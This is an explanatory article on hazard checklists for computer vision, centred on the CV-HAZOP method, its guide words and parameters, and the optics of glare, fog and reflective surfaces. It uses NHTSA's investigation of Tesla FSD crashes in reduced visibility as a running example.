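# Hazard checklists for computer vision systems

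## What counts as a hazard for a vision system

A hazard checklist for computer vision lists circumstances that can make a vision system lose or distort the information it needs. Computer vision software extracts information from images, such as whether a pedestrian is standing ahead of a car or how far away a wall is. Hazards include low sun, fog, half-hidden objects, a dirty lens, a noisy sensor and rounding errors in the software. Engineers use a checklist to decide which test images to collect and to find conditions missing from an existing collection. The AIT Austrian Institute of Technology published the best-known checklist, CV-HAZOP, in 2015.

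### The investigation of Tesla's camera-based system

Most of these circumstances are ordinary. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. FSD is a driver-assistance system that drives the car while a human supervises. In one of the crashes, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the car struck and killed a pedestrian.

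By March 2026 the investigation covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA then upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026).

FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a degradation detection system, which is supposed to recognise when the cameras stop producing usable images and warn the driver. NHTSA's engineering analysis focuses on this system. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either did not detect common conditions that had impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's replies led the agency to more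 crashes in similar conditions. In each of them, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Tesla started work on an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the NHTSA document that closed the preliminary stage, cites an April 2025 earnings call on which Tesla claimed that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation from glare. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had deployed the detector update or which cars had it. Much of Tesla's side of the case is not public. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the marked parts of Tesla's first response, arguing that they would help competitors.

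On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, with answers due by 12 August. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a separate crash on 13 October 2026, still describes the case as an engineering analysis and lists no step after the March upgrade.

Calculating a failure rate from nine crashes among 3.2 million cars would also require mileage data. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the July letter, includes a request for monthly mileage by driving mode. It counts a crash if visibility was reduced and FSD was running at any time from 15 seconds before the crash until its end, so the crashes on the list were not necessarily caused by glare or fog. The true number may also be higher, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying such crashes uniformly.

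### From the light source to the algorithm

To explain crashes like these, we need to know where information was lost. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, treats a vision system as a flow of information, which it defines as data that someone has assigned a meaning. The scene initially contains all the information the system needs, but only the part that light carries can reach a camera, and every stage on the way can remove or distort some of it.

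A car is driving west shortly before sunset, with a camera behind its dirty windscreen. A pedestrian is crossing the road ahead, between the camera and the sun. Haze in the air scatters a little of the sunlight. The side of the pedestrian's coat that faces the car is in shadow, so it reflects only light from the sky and the road. (Light may bounce off several objects before it reaches the camera.) The reflected light passes through the air again and enters the windscreen. Direct sunlight enters there too, and the dirt scatters it, so that some of it falls as a bright veil over the whole picture. The lens focuses this mixture on the sensor, which converts it to numbers, and the algorithm computes from those numbers whether there is a pedestrian.

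An 8-bit greyscale sensor gives each pixel a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Suppose that through clean glass the coat would have a value of 40 and the road behind it 80, twice as bright. If a veil of scattered sunlight adds 150 to both, the values become 190 and 230, and the road is only about a fifth brighter than the coat. Software could subtract the veil if the veil's strength were known, but the extra noise that comes with the extra light would remain. If the veil adds 220, the values should be 260 and 300, but the sensor records both as 255, its maximum. No processing of that frame alone can then distinguish the coat from the road.

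An earlier frame might still show the pedestrian, and a sensor that does not depend on visible light might still detect them, so the radar decision matters to the Tesla case. Electrek, which is openly critical of Tesla, has published private messages in which chief executive Elon Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would do better than cameras alone. He added that no such radar existed when Tesla made the choice, which Electrek's reporter disputes, and that ordinary radar adds more noise than signal. The point about noise is a real engineering argument, because a system with two sensors needs a rule for when they disagree, and a poor second sensor can make the combined result worse. Measurements are needed to show whether this applies to glare and dust. NHTSA has asked for the test records behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not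 public.

### Hazard, fault, failure and harm

A visual hazard is a circumstance that can cause a vision system to lose or distort the information it needs. Zendel and colleagues describe visual hazards as elements and "specific relations" that are known to be difficult for vision algorithms, and compare them to optical illusions in humans. The windscreen example involves such a relation. Dirt on the glass does little at noon with the sun overhead, and low sun through clean glass may obscure only a patch of the image. The problem arises when the glass is dirty, the sun is low, and the pedestrian is in line with it. Zendel and colleagues assign each hazard to the place where it first occurs, even though its effect appears only in the algorithm's output.

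NHTSA defines a narrower category, "reduced visibility conditions", as circumstances that the vehicle cannot clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. General rain may fall outside this definition because wipers deal with it, and darkness because headlights do. Dirt that a washer jet would remove is still a visual hazard while it is on the glass. In its letter, the agency also uses "potential hazards" to mean things on the road that a driver has to avoid, which would include a pedestrian, whereas a vision checklist uses "hazard" for conditions such as glare that hides the pedestrian.

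A fault is a defect in a component, such as a cracked lens, a dead row of pixels or a bug in the code. In the example, the car's camera and software work as designed and still fail to detect the pedestrian. Faults can also be visual hazards, since a cracked lens distorts information, but a search limited to faults would miss hazards such as the sun.

A failure is an output or action that falls short of what the system is supposed to deliver. Here, the list of detected objects does not contain the pedestrian. A car with a degradation detector can fail a second time if the detector does not report that the picture has become unusable. NHTSA alleges that this second failure is the defect. The agency has to show that the car should have detected that its camera could not cope with low sun and warned the driver in time. It does not have to show that a camera can cope with low sun.

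The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 adds the term triggering condition, for a condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction leading to hazardous behaviour. Low sun on dirty glass is a visual hazard on an empty road. It becomes a triggering condition in a scenario where the car, having detected nobody, keeps its speed towards someone who is there. (NHTSA's letter also contains the phrase "triggering conditions", but means by it whatever makes the degradation detector respond.)

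Harm is the final injury, death or damage, and the earlier events do not always lead to it. The sun may go behind a building before the algorithm fails to detect someone, or the driver may brake. Because a driver can prevent a collision after the software fails, the agency is also asking why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024.

### Why nobody can test every image

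Before a system goes on the road, its makers need evidence that it copes with such conditions. Software engineers divide this work into verification, which is checking that the program meets its specification, and validation, which is checking that the system meets the need it was built for, under difficult conditions as well as easy ones. Suppose the specification requires the software to report a pedestrian whenever its confidence score exceeds 0.5. The pedestrian in the glare scores 0.3, so the software reports nothing. This behavior meets the specification, so the software passes verification, but it fails validation because it missed a pedestrian.

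Validating a vision system means running its algorithm on test images and comparing the output with the ground truth, which is the correct answer for each image. In the example, the ground truth might be a hand-drawn outline around the pedestrian. This outline is hard to draw from the overexposed frame alone, so the images that are hardest for the algorithm are often also the hardest to label. When the same frame is used to test the degradation detector, the ground truth is "visibility degraded", regardless of where the pedestrian is.

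(Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", by which they mean images held back for tuning a model during development. That is a separate use of the word.)

Zendel and colleagues point out that robustness also has two meanings. Vision researchers mostly use the word in a statistical sense, for a method that still gives a good estimate when some data points are noise or outliers. Safety engineers use it for a system that handles abnormal situations and inputs safely. A detector can be robust in the first sense, with excellent average accuracy on noisy pictures, and still report an empty road with full confidence when the image is completely white. Safety engineers look for that kind of weakness by feeding a system broken or unexpected input.

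The obvious way to be sure would be to test everything, and the arithmetic rules it out. An 8-bit greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels, tiny by present standards, has 307,200 pixels with 256 possible values each. The number of different images is

256^(640 × 480) ≈ 10^739,811.

A patch of just 10 by 10 pixels can take about 10^241 forms. A machine that had checked a billion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^27. Nearly all possible images are meaningless speckle, but leaving those out helps less than one might hope.

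Random sampling does not solve the problem either, because the difficult combinations are rare. If low sun, dirty glass and a pedestrian in line with the sun come together in one frame of every 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 frames has about a 90% chance of containing no such frame. A model could then score very well on that sample without being tested in the situation that kills someone. Zendel and colleagues make a similar complaint about public benchmarks, which are meant to rank algorithms on a fixed set of images. Algorithms that score high on them often do poorly in the real world.

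Testers of ordinary software handle large input spaces by dividing the possible inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups that the program should treat alike, and testing one member of each. This is easy for a program that checks whether a customer is over 18, but not for images, because nobody can mathematically define the set of all images that show a tree. It is more practical to group images by what makes them difficult. A tester who cannot define "all images with a pedestrian" can still list low sun, fog, dirt on the glass and a coat the colour of the road, and make sure that each occurs in the test data. Testers can also use the list to see where further images would only repeat a difficulty the data already contains. These groups are looser than true equivalence classes, since a model that copes with thin haze may fail in thick fog.

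NHTSA is asking for much the same inventory after the fact. It asks how many examples in the data behind Tesla's degradation detector represent fog, glare and airborne dust, and how often the detector was right and wrong. It also asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless braking, and what drawbacks those changes had. A detector that raises fewer false alarms will usually miss more real cases, so both error counts are needed to judge it.

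### HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees

Someone still has to list the difficulties, and safety engineers had methods for that kind of search long before camera-guided cars existed.

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from a deviation, which can occur even when nothing is broken. Experts split the system into parts and name the parameters that describe each part. They then combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words, such as "more", "less" or "other than", and ask what each combination could mean. For example, "less" applied to the transparency of the windscreen could mean dirt. The experts then reason forwards to the consequences (scattered sunlight, lost contrast, a missed pedestrian) and, in ordinary industrial practice, also backwards to the causes.

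Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the components and the ways each can fail, then works forwards to the effect on the whole system. For example, a seized washer pump can leave dirt on the glass, which can cause the algorithm to miss a pedestrian. A variant, FMECA, also ranks failures by how critical they are. The method suits machines made of parts that break in known ways. FMEA can easily miss low sun, because the sun is not a component of the system.

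Fault tree analysis starts from the accident, here "car hits pedestrian", and works backwards through combinations of causes joined by AND and OR. The collision happens only if the software misses the pedestrian AND the driver does not brake in time. On one branch, the software misses the pedestrian because of low sun AND a dirty windscreen. The tree can also be used to estimate how often the accident will happen, but the probabilities of two events joined by AND can simply be multiplied only if the events are independent. If the software missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and the driver failed to brake one time in 100, multiplying the two would give one collision in 100,000 encounters. That calculation is not valid here, because the sun that washes out the camera image also shines in the driver's eyes.

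A fault tree also needs an analyst who already knows that dirt and low sun together can hide a pedestrian. Zendel and colleagues chose HAZOP because it can be used on systems that people know little about at the start, and because its guide words prompt experts to think of deviations they would otherwise have missed.

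## How the CV-HAZOP checklist was built

A HAZOP on a chemical plant starts from drawings of the plant. Zendel and colleagues had no such drawings, because they wanted one checklist for every kind of vision system. They had to draw up a general model first. Their study has five steps:

1. Model the system.
2. Divide the model into parts, which they call locations.
3. Choose parameters that describe each location.
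4. Choose guide words.
5. Interpret every combination of a parameter and a guide word, and work out what it would lead to.

### The information-flow model

Earlier models of vision, such as David Marr's from 1982, started from human perception. Zendel and colleagues started from the flow of information instead.

The CV-HAZOP checklist draws on several fields. Its basic model of a transmitter, a noisy channel and a receiver comes from information theory. The sampling theorem describes what a camera loses when it turns a continuous scene into a grid of pixels. For example, stripes that repeat every 1.5 pixels appear in the image as false stripes that repeat every 3 pixels. The rendering equation, which graphics programmers use to calculate what a virtual camera would record, describes what affects light as it travels through a scene.

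In the resulting model, light carries information outside the vision system, and digital data carries it inside. The model contains a loop because light can pass through the medium and bounce off objects any number of times before it reaches the observer, the camera.

Some changes to the light are useful. For example, certain depth cameras project a pattern onto the scene and calculate distances from how it deforms. The analysts left out such helpful effects, according to a longer 2017 version of the study reprinted in Zendel's *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (2023). They did include the ways these effects can fail, such as when several projectors disturb each other's patterns.

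### Seven locations

The model has seven locations:

- **Light sources**, such as the sun or a lamp.
- **Medium**, the air, water or other material that light passes through.
- **Object**, the properties of a single thing in the scene.
- **Objects**, the relations between several things in the scene.
- **Observer optomechanics**, the lens, the aperture and other optical and mechanical parts of the camera.
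- **Observer electronics**, the sensor and the circuits that turn light into data.
- **Algorithm**, the software that interprets the data.

The checklist separates "object" from "objects" because the model has a loop in which light can go from one object to another. When a van hides half a pedestrian, the hazard comes from their positions, not from any unusual property of either. Zendel and colleagues divided the camera in two only for convenience. The checklist uses seven locations, but a short article about the project by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger names five, with one each for objects and the observer.

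Assigning each hazard to the location where it first occurs helps testers reproduce it. For example, an overexposed patch in an image may come from a lamp that is too bright, a mirror-like surface or a sensor that collected light for too long. The images could look the same, but a tester would have to change something different to reproduce each one. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, a copy of the full list with a later user's annotations, therefore lists these cases separately under light sources (row 125), object (row 479) and observer electronics (row 1120).

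Row 89 of that copy, on the spectrum of light sources, still contains one of the analysts' working notes in place of a hazard. The note is a reminder that objects which re-emit light at other wavelengths, such as fluorescent safety vests, belong in the analysis of the object. A vest sends light towards the camera, as a lamp does, but the colour first changes at the vest.

### Parameters

Zendel and colleagues chose 52 parameters for the seven locations. Light sources have eight of them: number, position, area, spectrum, texture, intensity, beam properties and wave properties. The medium has five:

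| Parameter of the medium | What it describes | A hazard from the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How much the medium dims light of each wavelength over a given distance | Distant objects are too faint to detect |
| Spectrum | The colour of the medium | An object of similar colour blends into it |
| Texture | Patterns caused by uneven density or by surfaces such as water waves | An opaque patch looks like a solid object |
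| Wave properties | Polarisation (the direction in which light waves vibrate) and coherence (whether the waves stay in step) | Colours and contrast change with the direction of a camera that has a polarising filter |
| Particles | The effects of the particles that make up the medium | A cluster of particles looks like a real object |

The number of parameters per location is a compromise, because too few will probably leave gaps in the analysis and too many lead the experts to record the same hazard repeatedly under different names. Even with five parameters, the medium has some overlap, since fog could go under transparency or particles. The checklist handles this with a cross-reference from one of the rows for "more particles" to "less transparency".

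### Guide words

Every HAZOP uses the seven basic guide words in the table below. Zendel and colleagues adapted or added ten more because images depend so much on where things are and when they happen.

| Group | Guide word | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | No | No information is available | A surface reflects no light |
| Basic | More | The quantity is above the expected level | The light has a higher average frequency than expected |
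| Basic | Less | The quantity is below the expected level | The medium is thinner than expected |
| Basic | As well as | Something extra is present | Two lights shine on the same object |
| Basic | Part of | Only a part is present | Another object covers part of the object |
| Basic | Reverse | The opposite of the intention happens | A light source casts a shadow |
| Basic | Other than | Something completely different is present | A light source emits a different pattern |
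| Spatial | Where else | The position or direction is unexpected | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction |
| Spatial | Spatial periodic | The effect is regular in space | A lamp projects a repeating pattern |
| Spatial | Spatial aperiodic | The effect is irregular in space | An object has a random texture |
| Spatial | Close / remote | The effect depends on distance | Distant objects appear too small |
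| Spatial | In front of / behind | The effect depends on relative position | One object hides another completely |
| Temporal | Early / late | Something departs from the schedule | The camera's iris opens too early |
| Temporal | Before / after | Events happen in the wrong order | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |
| Temporal | Faster / slower | Something has the wrong speed | An object moves faster than expected |
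| Temporal | Temporal periodic | The effect is regular in time | A light flickers at 50 Hz |
| Temporal | Temporal aperiodic | The effect is irregular in time | A light cuts out at random |

In a chemical plant, "more" and "less" are relative to a value that an engineer specified, such as the flow through a pipe. Conditions such as the weather have no specified value, so in the checklist the words are relative to what the vision system's developers expected or to the images they trained it on.

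Deviations that seem favorable therefore count too. Applying the guide word "more" to the transparency of the medium produces unusually clear air, which few people would list alongside fog if they were naming difficult weather from memory. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* gives two hazards for that combination: overexposure, and wrong matches caused by higher contrast than expected.

An expert who works through the whole model has to consider each guide word 52 times, once for each parameter, so Zendel and colleagues tried to avoid guide words that overlap.

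### From a combination to an entry

For each combination, every contributor was supposed to write down at least one meaning, a concrete situation that fits the words. The contributor then worked out the direct consequences and, from those, the hazards. A consequence counts as a hazard only if it makes the vision system perform worse.

**Light sources / intensity / more.** Here, "more" means that a light source shines more strongly than expected. The consequence is too much light in the scene. This could help in a dark warehouse, but it can also push the sensor to its maximum value, as the glare did with the coat and the road in the windscreen example. The hazard is overexposure of the lit objects.

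**Object / texture / no.** The object has no texture, meaning no variation in brightness or colour across its surface, as with a freshly painted white wall. The consequence is that the object looks uniform. This is harmless for many algorithms, but a stereo system calculates distance by finding the same point of the wall in the images from a left and a right camera. Suppose the algorithm takes a small patch from the left image, in which every pixel has the value 200, and slides it along the corresponding line of the right image. If all the pixels there are also 200, the difference is zero at every position, so no position is a better match than any other. The published hazard is that the algorithm cannot find reliable correspondences. The full list has a more general wording, that algorithms based on texture will not work, and a second row (445) about the shortage of corners and edges.

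**Observer electronics / exposure / less.** The exposure time is shorter than expected, so the sensor captures less light for each image. The hazard is underexposure, in which dark details become too similar to tell apart. Row 1124 of the full list also includes a stronger effect from disturbances that usually average out over time. Photon noise is one of these. A pixel that collects 400 photons on average is typically off by about √400 = 20, or 5%. If the exposure time falls to a quarter, the pixel collects 100 photons and is typically off by about 10, or 10%. Brightening the image afterwards does not reduce this percentage, because it multiplies the error along with the signal.

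The last column of the list is called "hazards" in the 2015 study, "example" in the 2017 version and "risk" in the annotated copy. In all three, the column's entry for the bright light source contains the words "Overexposure of lit objects". The 2017 version also includes writing an example as a sixth step.

### 884 combinations, 947 entries

With 52 parameters and 17 guide words, the experts had 884 combinations to consider. This took a year, including meetings to compare results, and produced 947 unique and meaningful entries.

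There can be more entries than combinations because one combination can have several meanings, and one meaning can have several consequences. "More" applied to the particles of the medium has six rows in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*. Four are about a larger number of particles, one is about larger particles, and one is about particles bigger than the wavelength of the light. Paired guide words also add entries. For example, "close / remote" counts as one guide word in the calculation, but each word has its own rows in the checklist. Counting both words of all five pairs gives 22 guide words and 1,144 combinations.

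Zendel and colleagues classed a combination as meaningless if no contributor could think of an interpretation, and many combinations were. The basic guide words worked well in most places. "Close" and "remote" did not apply to the camera's electronics, and spatial guide words did not suit a number of parameters elsewhere. The temporal guide words fit the medium and the camera's optics poorly, since a lens does not normally do anything early or late, but they occasionally produced something an expert might not have thought of. For example, applying "temporal aperiodic" to the optics led to the observation that a lens's effect on polarisation can drift with temperature and age.

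Other interpretations look forced. Applying "faster" to the spectrum of a light source produced row 98, in which the source moves so fast that the Doppler effect changes its colour. For a headlamp approaching at 180 km/h, the shift in green light is about 0.0001 nanometres, far too small for an ordinary camera to detect. The physics is correct, but hardly any user will need the entry. Because the list includes entries like this, 947 is a poor estimate of the number of hazards a given system faces, and anyone who uses the list has to narrow it to the entries relevant to the task.

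The method also changes one parameter at a time. The dirty windscreen in low sun combines two deviations, and no step of the procedure ensures that anyone considers them together. Some rows do mention a second condition. In row 197, for example, a colourless medium may go undetected if it is also very transparent. Checking all pairs would have meant 884 × 883 / 2 = 390,286 combinations, too many for a team that needed a year for the single deviations.

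### Why some sources give 1,470 entries

Published counts of the checklist's entries vary. The 2015 study gives "more than 900" in its abstract and 947 in its text. Zendel's 2023 dissertation gives "over 1000 entries" in its abstract and 1,470 in its body, with a reference to the online list.

The numbering suggests that most of the 1,470 rows in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, and perhaps all, existed by 2017. The rows run from 0 to 1469. The 2017 version of the study still gives a total of 947, but its tables contain entry numbers as high as 1350. The numbers also match the online rows: in both, 125 is the bright light source and 1154 is the sensor with a higher resolution than expected.

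The two totals, 947 and 1,470, probably count different things. Some rows in the online file repeat the meaning of the row above with another consequence, some contain only a reference such as "See Less", and a few have the word "MISSING" where the meaning should be. The first 178 rows cover light sources and contain about 110 distinct meanings, leaving out the empty rows. If the proportion were the same throughout the list, the total would be a little over 900. This is a rough check on one location, but it is consistent with 947 being the number of distinct meanings and 1,470 the number of lines in the file.

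Zendel and colleagues originally published the list on their own website, and Zendel's dissertation describes it as freely available online in 2023. Readers can also find the list in the annotated copy on a personal GitHub site. A later user added the colours and comments in that copy to mark rows they considered unrelated to safety-relevant image transformations or not applicable to their approach.

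### How far the list depends on its experts

Guide words only prompt experts, who have to come up with the hazards themselves. Given "medium / particles / as well as", one expert may think of rain mixed with dust and another of insects in a swarm. A different team would have written a different list, so CV-HAZOP may reflect what a few engineers happened to have seen rather than what makes vision difficult.

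Zendel and colleagues answer this with redundancy. Several contributors worked through the same combinations, then compared and discussed their results. At least three of the study's four authors covered each location, and six more experts contributed from Siemens in Munich, an image-processing institute in Heidelberg, the Fraunhofer institute IPA and AIT itself. (That makes ten people, although Zendel and colleagues give the number as nine in their short article.)

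If three experts work independently and each has a 60% chance of thinking of a particular hazard, the chance that at least one of them thinks of it is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. This benefit depends on keeping hazards that only one person found. The team's rule kept them, because it counted a combination as meaningful if even one contributor had an interpretation for it. The rule also let in oddities such as the Doppler shift. This is sensible for a checklist, since a superfluous row takes the user a few seconds to read, while a missing one can leave a dangerous situation untested.

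The 94% holds only if the experts' blind spots are unrelated, but colleagues in the same field usually have related ones. If none of them has worked with underwater cameras, a third expert adds little about underwater hazards. The rows on calibration give some idea of the team's background. Several list stereo camera errors or the failure of "visual servoing" (using camera images to control a robot's movement) as consequences. These are real problems, but specialists in medical imaging would probably have come up with others.

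The overlap between the experts' lists would help estimate how many hazards they missed. Suppose one expert finds 60 hazards and another finds 50, with 40 in common. The second expert has found two thirds of the first one's list. If that expert also found two thirds of all hazards, the total is about 75, and the pair, who found 70 between them, missed about five. If the experts share blind spots, the true number of misses would be higher. Zendel and colleagues do not report how much the contributors' separate results overlapped, so nobody can make this estimate for CV-HAZOP from the published study.

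Redundancy also did not catch every error. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has no row for "less" under the intensity of light sources, although rows 148 and 185 both refer the reader to one. The omission does little damage, because dim light also appears under the number and position of light sources. But a light that is weaker than expected is among the most obvious hazards in the scheme, so the file may also be missing rows for less obvious ones.

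A more serious limit is that redundancy applied only to interpreting the combinations. All the contributors used the same model, 52 parameters and 17 guide words. If a property of the scene is not among the parameters, no combination will prompt anyone to consider it, however many experts take part.

Zendel and colleagues call the checklist "exhaustive" early in the 2015 study, but write at the end that they do not consider it final. They planned to add lessons from tests and from systems in use, and in their short article they invited everyone to contribute improvements, which they would moderate. The annotated copy shows no obvious sign of these additions. Its numbering still matches the tables from 2017, and its last rows continue the original analysis of the algorithm. The best way to test the experts' influence on the list would be to have a second team, from another branch of computer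 vision, build its own without looking at the first.

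## Hazards in the scene: light, air and objects

More than half of the rows in the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, numbers 0 to 770, concern the scene in front of the camera. Most describe light that is ambiguous when it reaches the camera. Two different things may send it nearly the same light, such as a grey coat and a grey road, or one thing may look like another, such as a reflection in a mirror that looks like a real object.

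Many rows are abstract. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, Honauer and colleagues, 2017) rewrote some of them as concrete scenes for stereo vision and kept the original row numbers. Row 21, a light source near the camera, became a room with a single candle.

### Light sources

The share of light that a matt surface reflects is called its reflectance. A camera records only the reflected light, which is the incoming light multiplied by the reflectance. If 1,000 units of sunlight fall on a dark coat with a reflectance of 0.1, the coat reflects 100 units. A pale coat in the shade with a reflectance of 0.8 reflects the same amount if it receives 125 units. The two pixels are identical, so an algorithm can tell the coats apart only from their surroundings.

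Too few light sources (rows 3–5) leave parts of the scene dark and make shadows more numerous and sharper. The sun appears about half a degree wide, so when it is overhead, an object 2 m above the road casts a shadow with an edge only about 2 cm wide. An algorithm can mistake such a sharp edge for the border of an object or a painted line.

Too many light sources (rows 1–2) can overexpose the whole image. They also fill in each other's shadows, which hinders algorithms that use shadows to locate objects. Without a shadow to show whether a ball is touching the floor, a small ball in the air can look like a larger one further away on the ground.

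Light from a small source, such as a candle, weakens with the square of the distance. If a white cup half a metre from the candle has a pixel value of 250, the same cup at 5 m has a value of only 2.5, which is easily lost in the noise. A longer exposure would make the far cup visible but overexpose the near one.

A light source that is too strong (row 125) pushes the sensor to its maximum, as in the windscreen example. Rows 45–48 cover the effects of a source that is itself in the picture: overexposure around the source, reflections from the optics, false rays, and blooming, in which charge spills from full pixels into their neighbours. Some of these effects arise inside the camera, but the checklist puts them under light sources because they start with unexpected light.

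Light from an unexpected direction (rows 30–31) changes which surfaces are bright and where the shadows fall, so an algorithm trained with light from the expected direction may detect less. When the sun is directly behind the camera, most shadows fall behind the objects that cast them, out of view. A kerb the same colour as the road can then disappear, because only its shading made it visible (row 50).

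A light can also project a pattern (rows 102–103). Sunlight through railings puts bright stripes on a plain road, and by the same arithmetic as for the two coats, a sunlit stripe can have the same pixel value as a painted one. A lane-marking detector may then report markings that do not exist. The stripes can help stereo vision, because they give the algorithm something to match on a plain surface. The 2017 stereo version of row 102 therefore requires a second, very similar pattern on another object nearby, which the algorithm could match by mistake.

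Most of the checklist's shadow hazards are under "objects" (rows 641–685), because a shadow needs one object to cast it and another to receive it. These hazards include shadows that hide what is inside them (row 651) and shadows that move so slowly that the algorithm treats them as part of a surface (row 685).

### The medium

Fog droplets scatter light. Some of the light from a distant object leaves the line of sight, and some daylight from elsewhere enters it. The usual model combines the two effects:

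observed = true × t + airlight × (1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

Here "true" is the brightness the camera would record through clear air, and "airlight" is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing behind it is visible. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through d metres of fog, and β is the fog's density per metre.

Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. For a visibility of 100 m, exp(−100β) = 0.05, so β = ln(20)/100, or about 0.03 per metre. At 50 m, t = exp(−0.03 × 50), so about 22% of the contrast remains.

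In clear air, the coat and the road from the windscreen example had pixel values of 40 and 80. The table shows their values in this fog, with an airlight of 200 and a sensor whose values are proportional to the light.

| Distance | Transmission | Coat | Road | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 100% | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 10 m | 74% | 81 | 111 | 30 |
| 25 m | 47% | 124 | 143 | 19 |
| 50 m | 22% | 164 | 173 | 9 |
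| 100 m | 5% | 192 | 194 | 2 |

Dirt on the windscreen added the same veil of light to the coat and the road regardless of their distance. The veil from fog grows with distance, so removing it requires the distance to the object at each pixel, which may be what the software is meant to measure. The software then has to subtract the airlight and divide by t, which also multiplies the noise by about 4.5 at 50 m and 20 at 100 m.

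The 5% threshold is also a convention based on human sight. A detector that needs a difference of 20 between coat and road would miss the pedestrian at 25 m, although the official visibility is 100 m.

The equation describes uniform fog in daylight. At night, light from a car's headlights travels through the fog to the pedestrian and back, so the share that gets through is t², or 5% at 50 m. Droplets just in front of the car also scatter some of this light back into the camera.

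In the checklist, row 183 (a medium thicker than expected) and row 254 (the "fog effect") cover fog. Row 194 adds that the effect depends on distance. In 2015, Zendel and colleagues examined three stereo datasets and found that many effects of the medium were missing from all three, so a good score on those datasets is weak evidence that a system can handle fog.

Other media differ in the size, colour and distribution of their particles:

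- **Rain and snow** have particles large enough to appear one by one, and a stereo algorithm can match a flake in one image with a different flake in the other (row 244). A large raindrop falls at several metres per second, so in an exposure of a hundredth of a second it draws a streak a few centimetres long (row 271). Slow flakes stay sharp, and averaging successive frames may not remove them (row 273).
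- **Spray** behind a lorry consists of drops that have broken into many smaller ones (row 255). It hides the vehicle that makes it and leaves the neighbouring lane clear, so detection can be good in one part of the image and poor in another (row 259).
- **Dust** gives the airlight a colour. Distant objects fade towards brown, and an algorithm that relies on colour can confuse them.
- **Smoke** can absorb light as well as scatter it. Objects behind black smoke fade towards black, and a dense patch can look solid (row 219). An emergency-braking system might then stop for a cloud.

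Heat shimmer can occur even in air without particles. Hot air is thinner than cool air and bends light slightly less, so light passing through a turbulent mixture of the two arrives from changing directions, and the object's outline wobbles or breaks into pieces (row 204). Row 272 lists the resulting streaks, called schlieren, but gives the cause as Brillouin scattering, a far weaker interaction between light and sound-like vibrations. The actual cause is ordinary refraction. A tester who took the row literally would look for the wrong effect, when a patch of hot asphalt would reproduce the hazard.

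Refraction also makes things under still water appear displaced (row 189). From directly above, a pool 1 m deep looks only about 75 cm deep, so a robot arm that relied on the camera would stop short of the bottom.

### Single objects

Some objects are difficult even in good light and clear air. Stereo vision shows why, because its assumptions about surfaces are explicit. According to Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2016), in *UnrealStereo*, most stereo algorithms choose the depths that minimise

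total cost = sum of matching costs + λ × sum of smoothness costs.

The matching cost is high if a patch in the left image differs from its supposed match in the right one. The smoothness cost is high if neighbouring pixels get very different depths, and λ sets the weight of this cost. Some simpler algorithms use only the matching cost.

The hazard in row 444 is a lack of texture. On a blank wall, every position matches equally well, so the smoothness cost determines the depth by filling in the wall from the nearest points with usable texture, such as the edge of a door. Zhang and colleagues point out that this gets harder as the blank region grows. Smoothness is also a bad assumption for fences and bushes, where the depth jumps from one pixel to the next.

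**Very low reflectance** (rows 475–477). If white paper with a reflectance of 0.9 has a pixel value of 255, black cloth with a reflectance of 0.02 has a value of about 6. Two folds in the cloth that differ in brightness by 20% then differ in pixel value by only about 1, so the cloth becomes a flat dark shape that an algorithm can mistake for a shadow.

**Mirror surfaces** (rows 478–479). Matching assumes that a point on a surface looks the same to both cameras. A highlight breaks this assumption because its brightness depends on the viewing angle, so it appears at different places on the object in the left and right images. A flat mirror can cause an error that is harder to detect. If the cameras are 3 m from a mirror and a person stands 2 m in front of it, the reflection matches perfectly at a measured distance of 5 m. The algorithm then places a person 2 m behind the mirror, and the matching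 cost shows no sign of the error.

**Transparency** (rows 502–504). A pane of clear glass reflects roughly 8% of the light that hits it head-on and lets most of the rest through, so one pixel can combine light from two scenes. If the daytime sky has a brightness of 1,000 and the room behind a window has a brightness of 20, a camera on the street receives about 80 units from the sky and 18 from the room, so the window looks like a mirror. At night, with the lamps on inside, light from the room dominates and the glass itself may be invisible, so a delivery robot could encounter both hazards at the same door.

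Mirrors, glass and dark materials also make it harder to obtain ground truth, the correct answers against which a vision system's output is checked. Zendel and colleagues note that such surfaces disturbed the laser scanner that supplied the ground truth for KITTI, a collection of street scenes for testing stereo vision.

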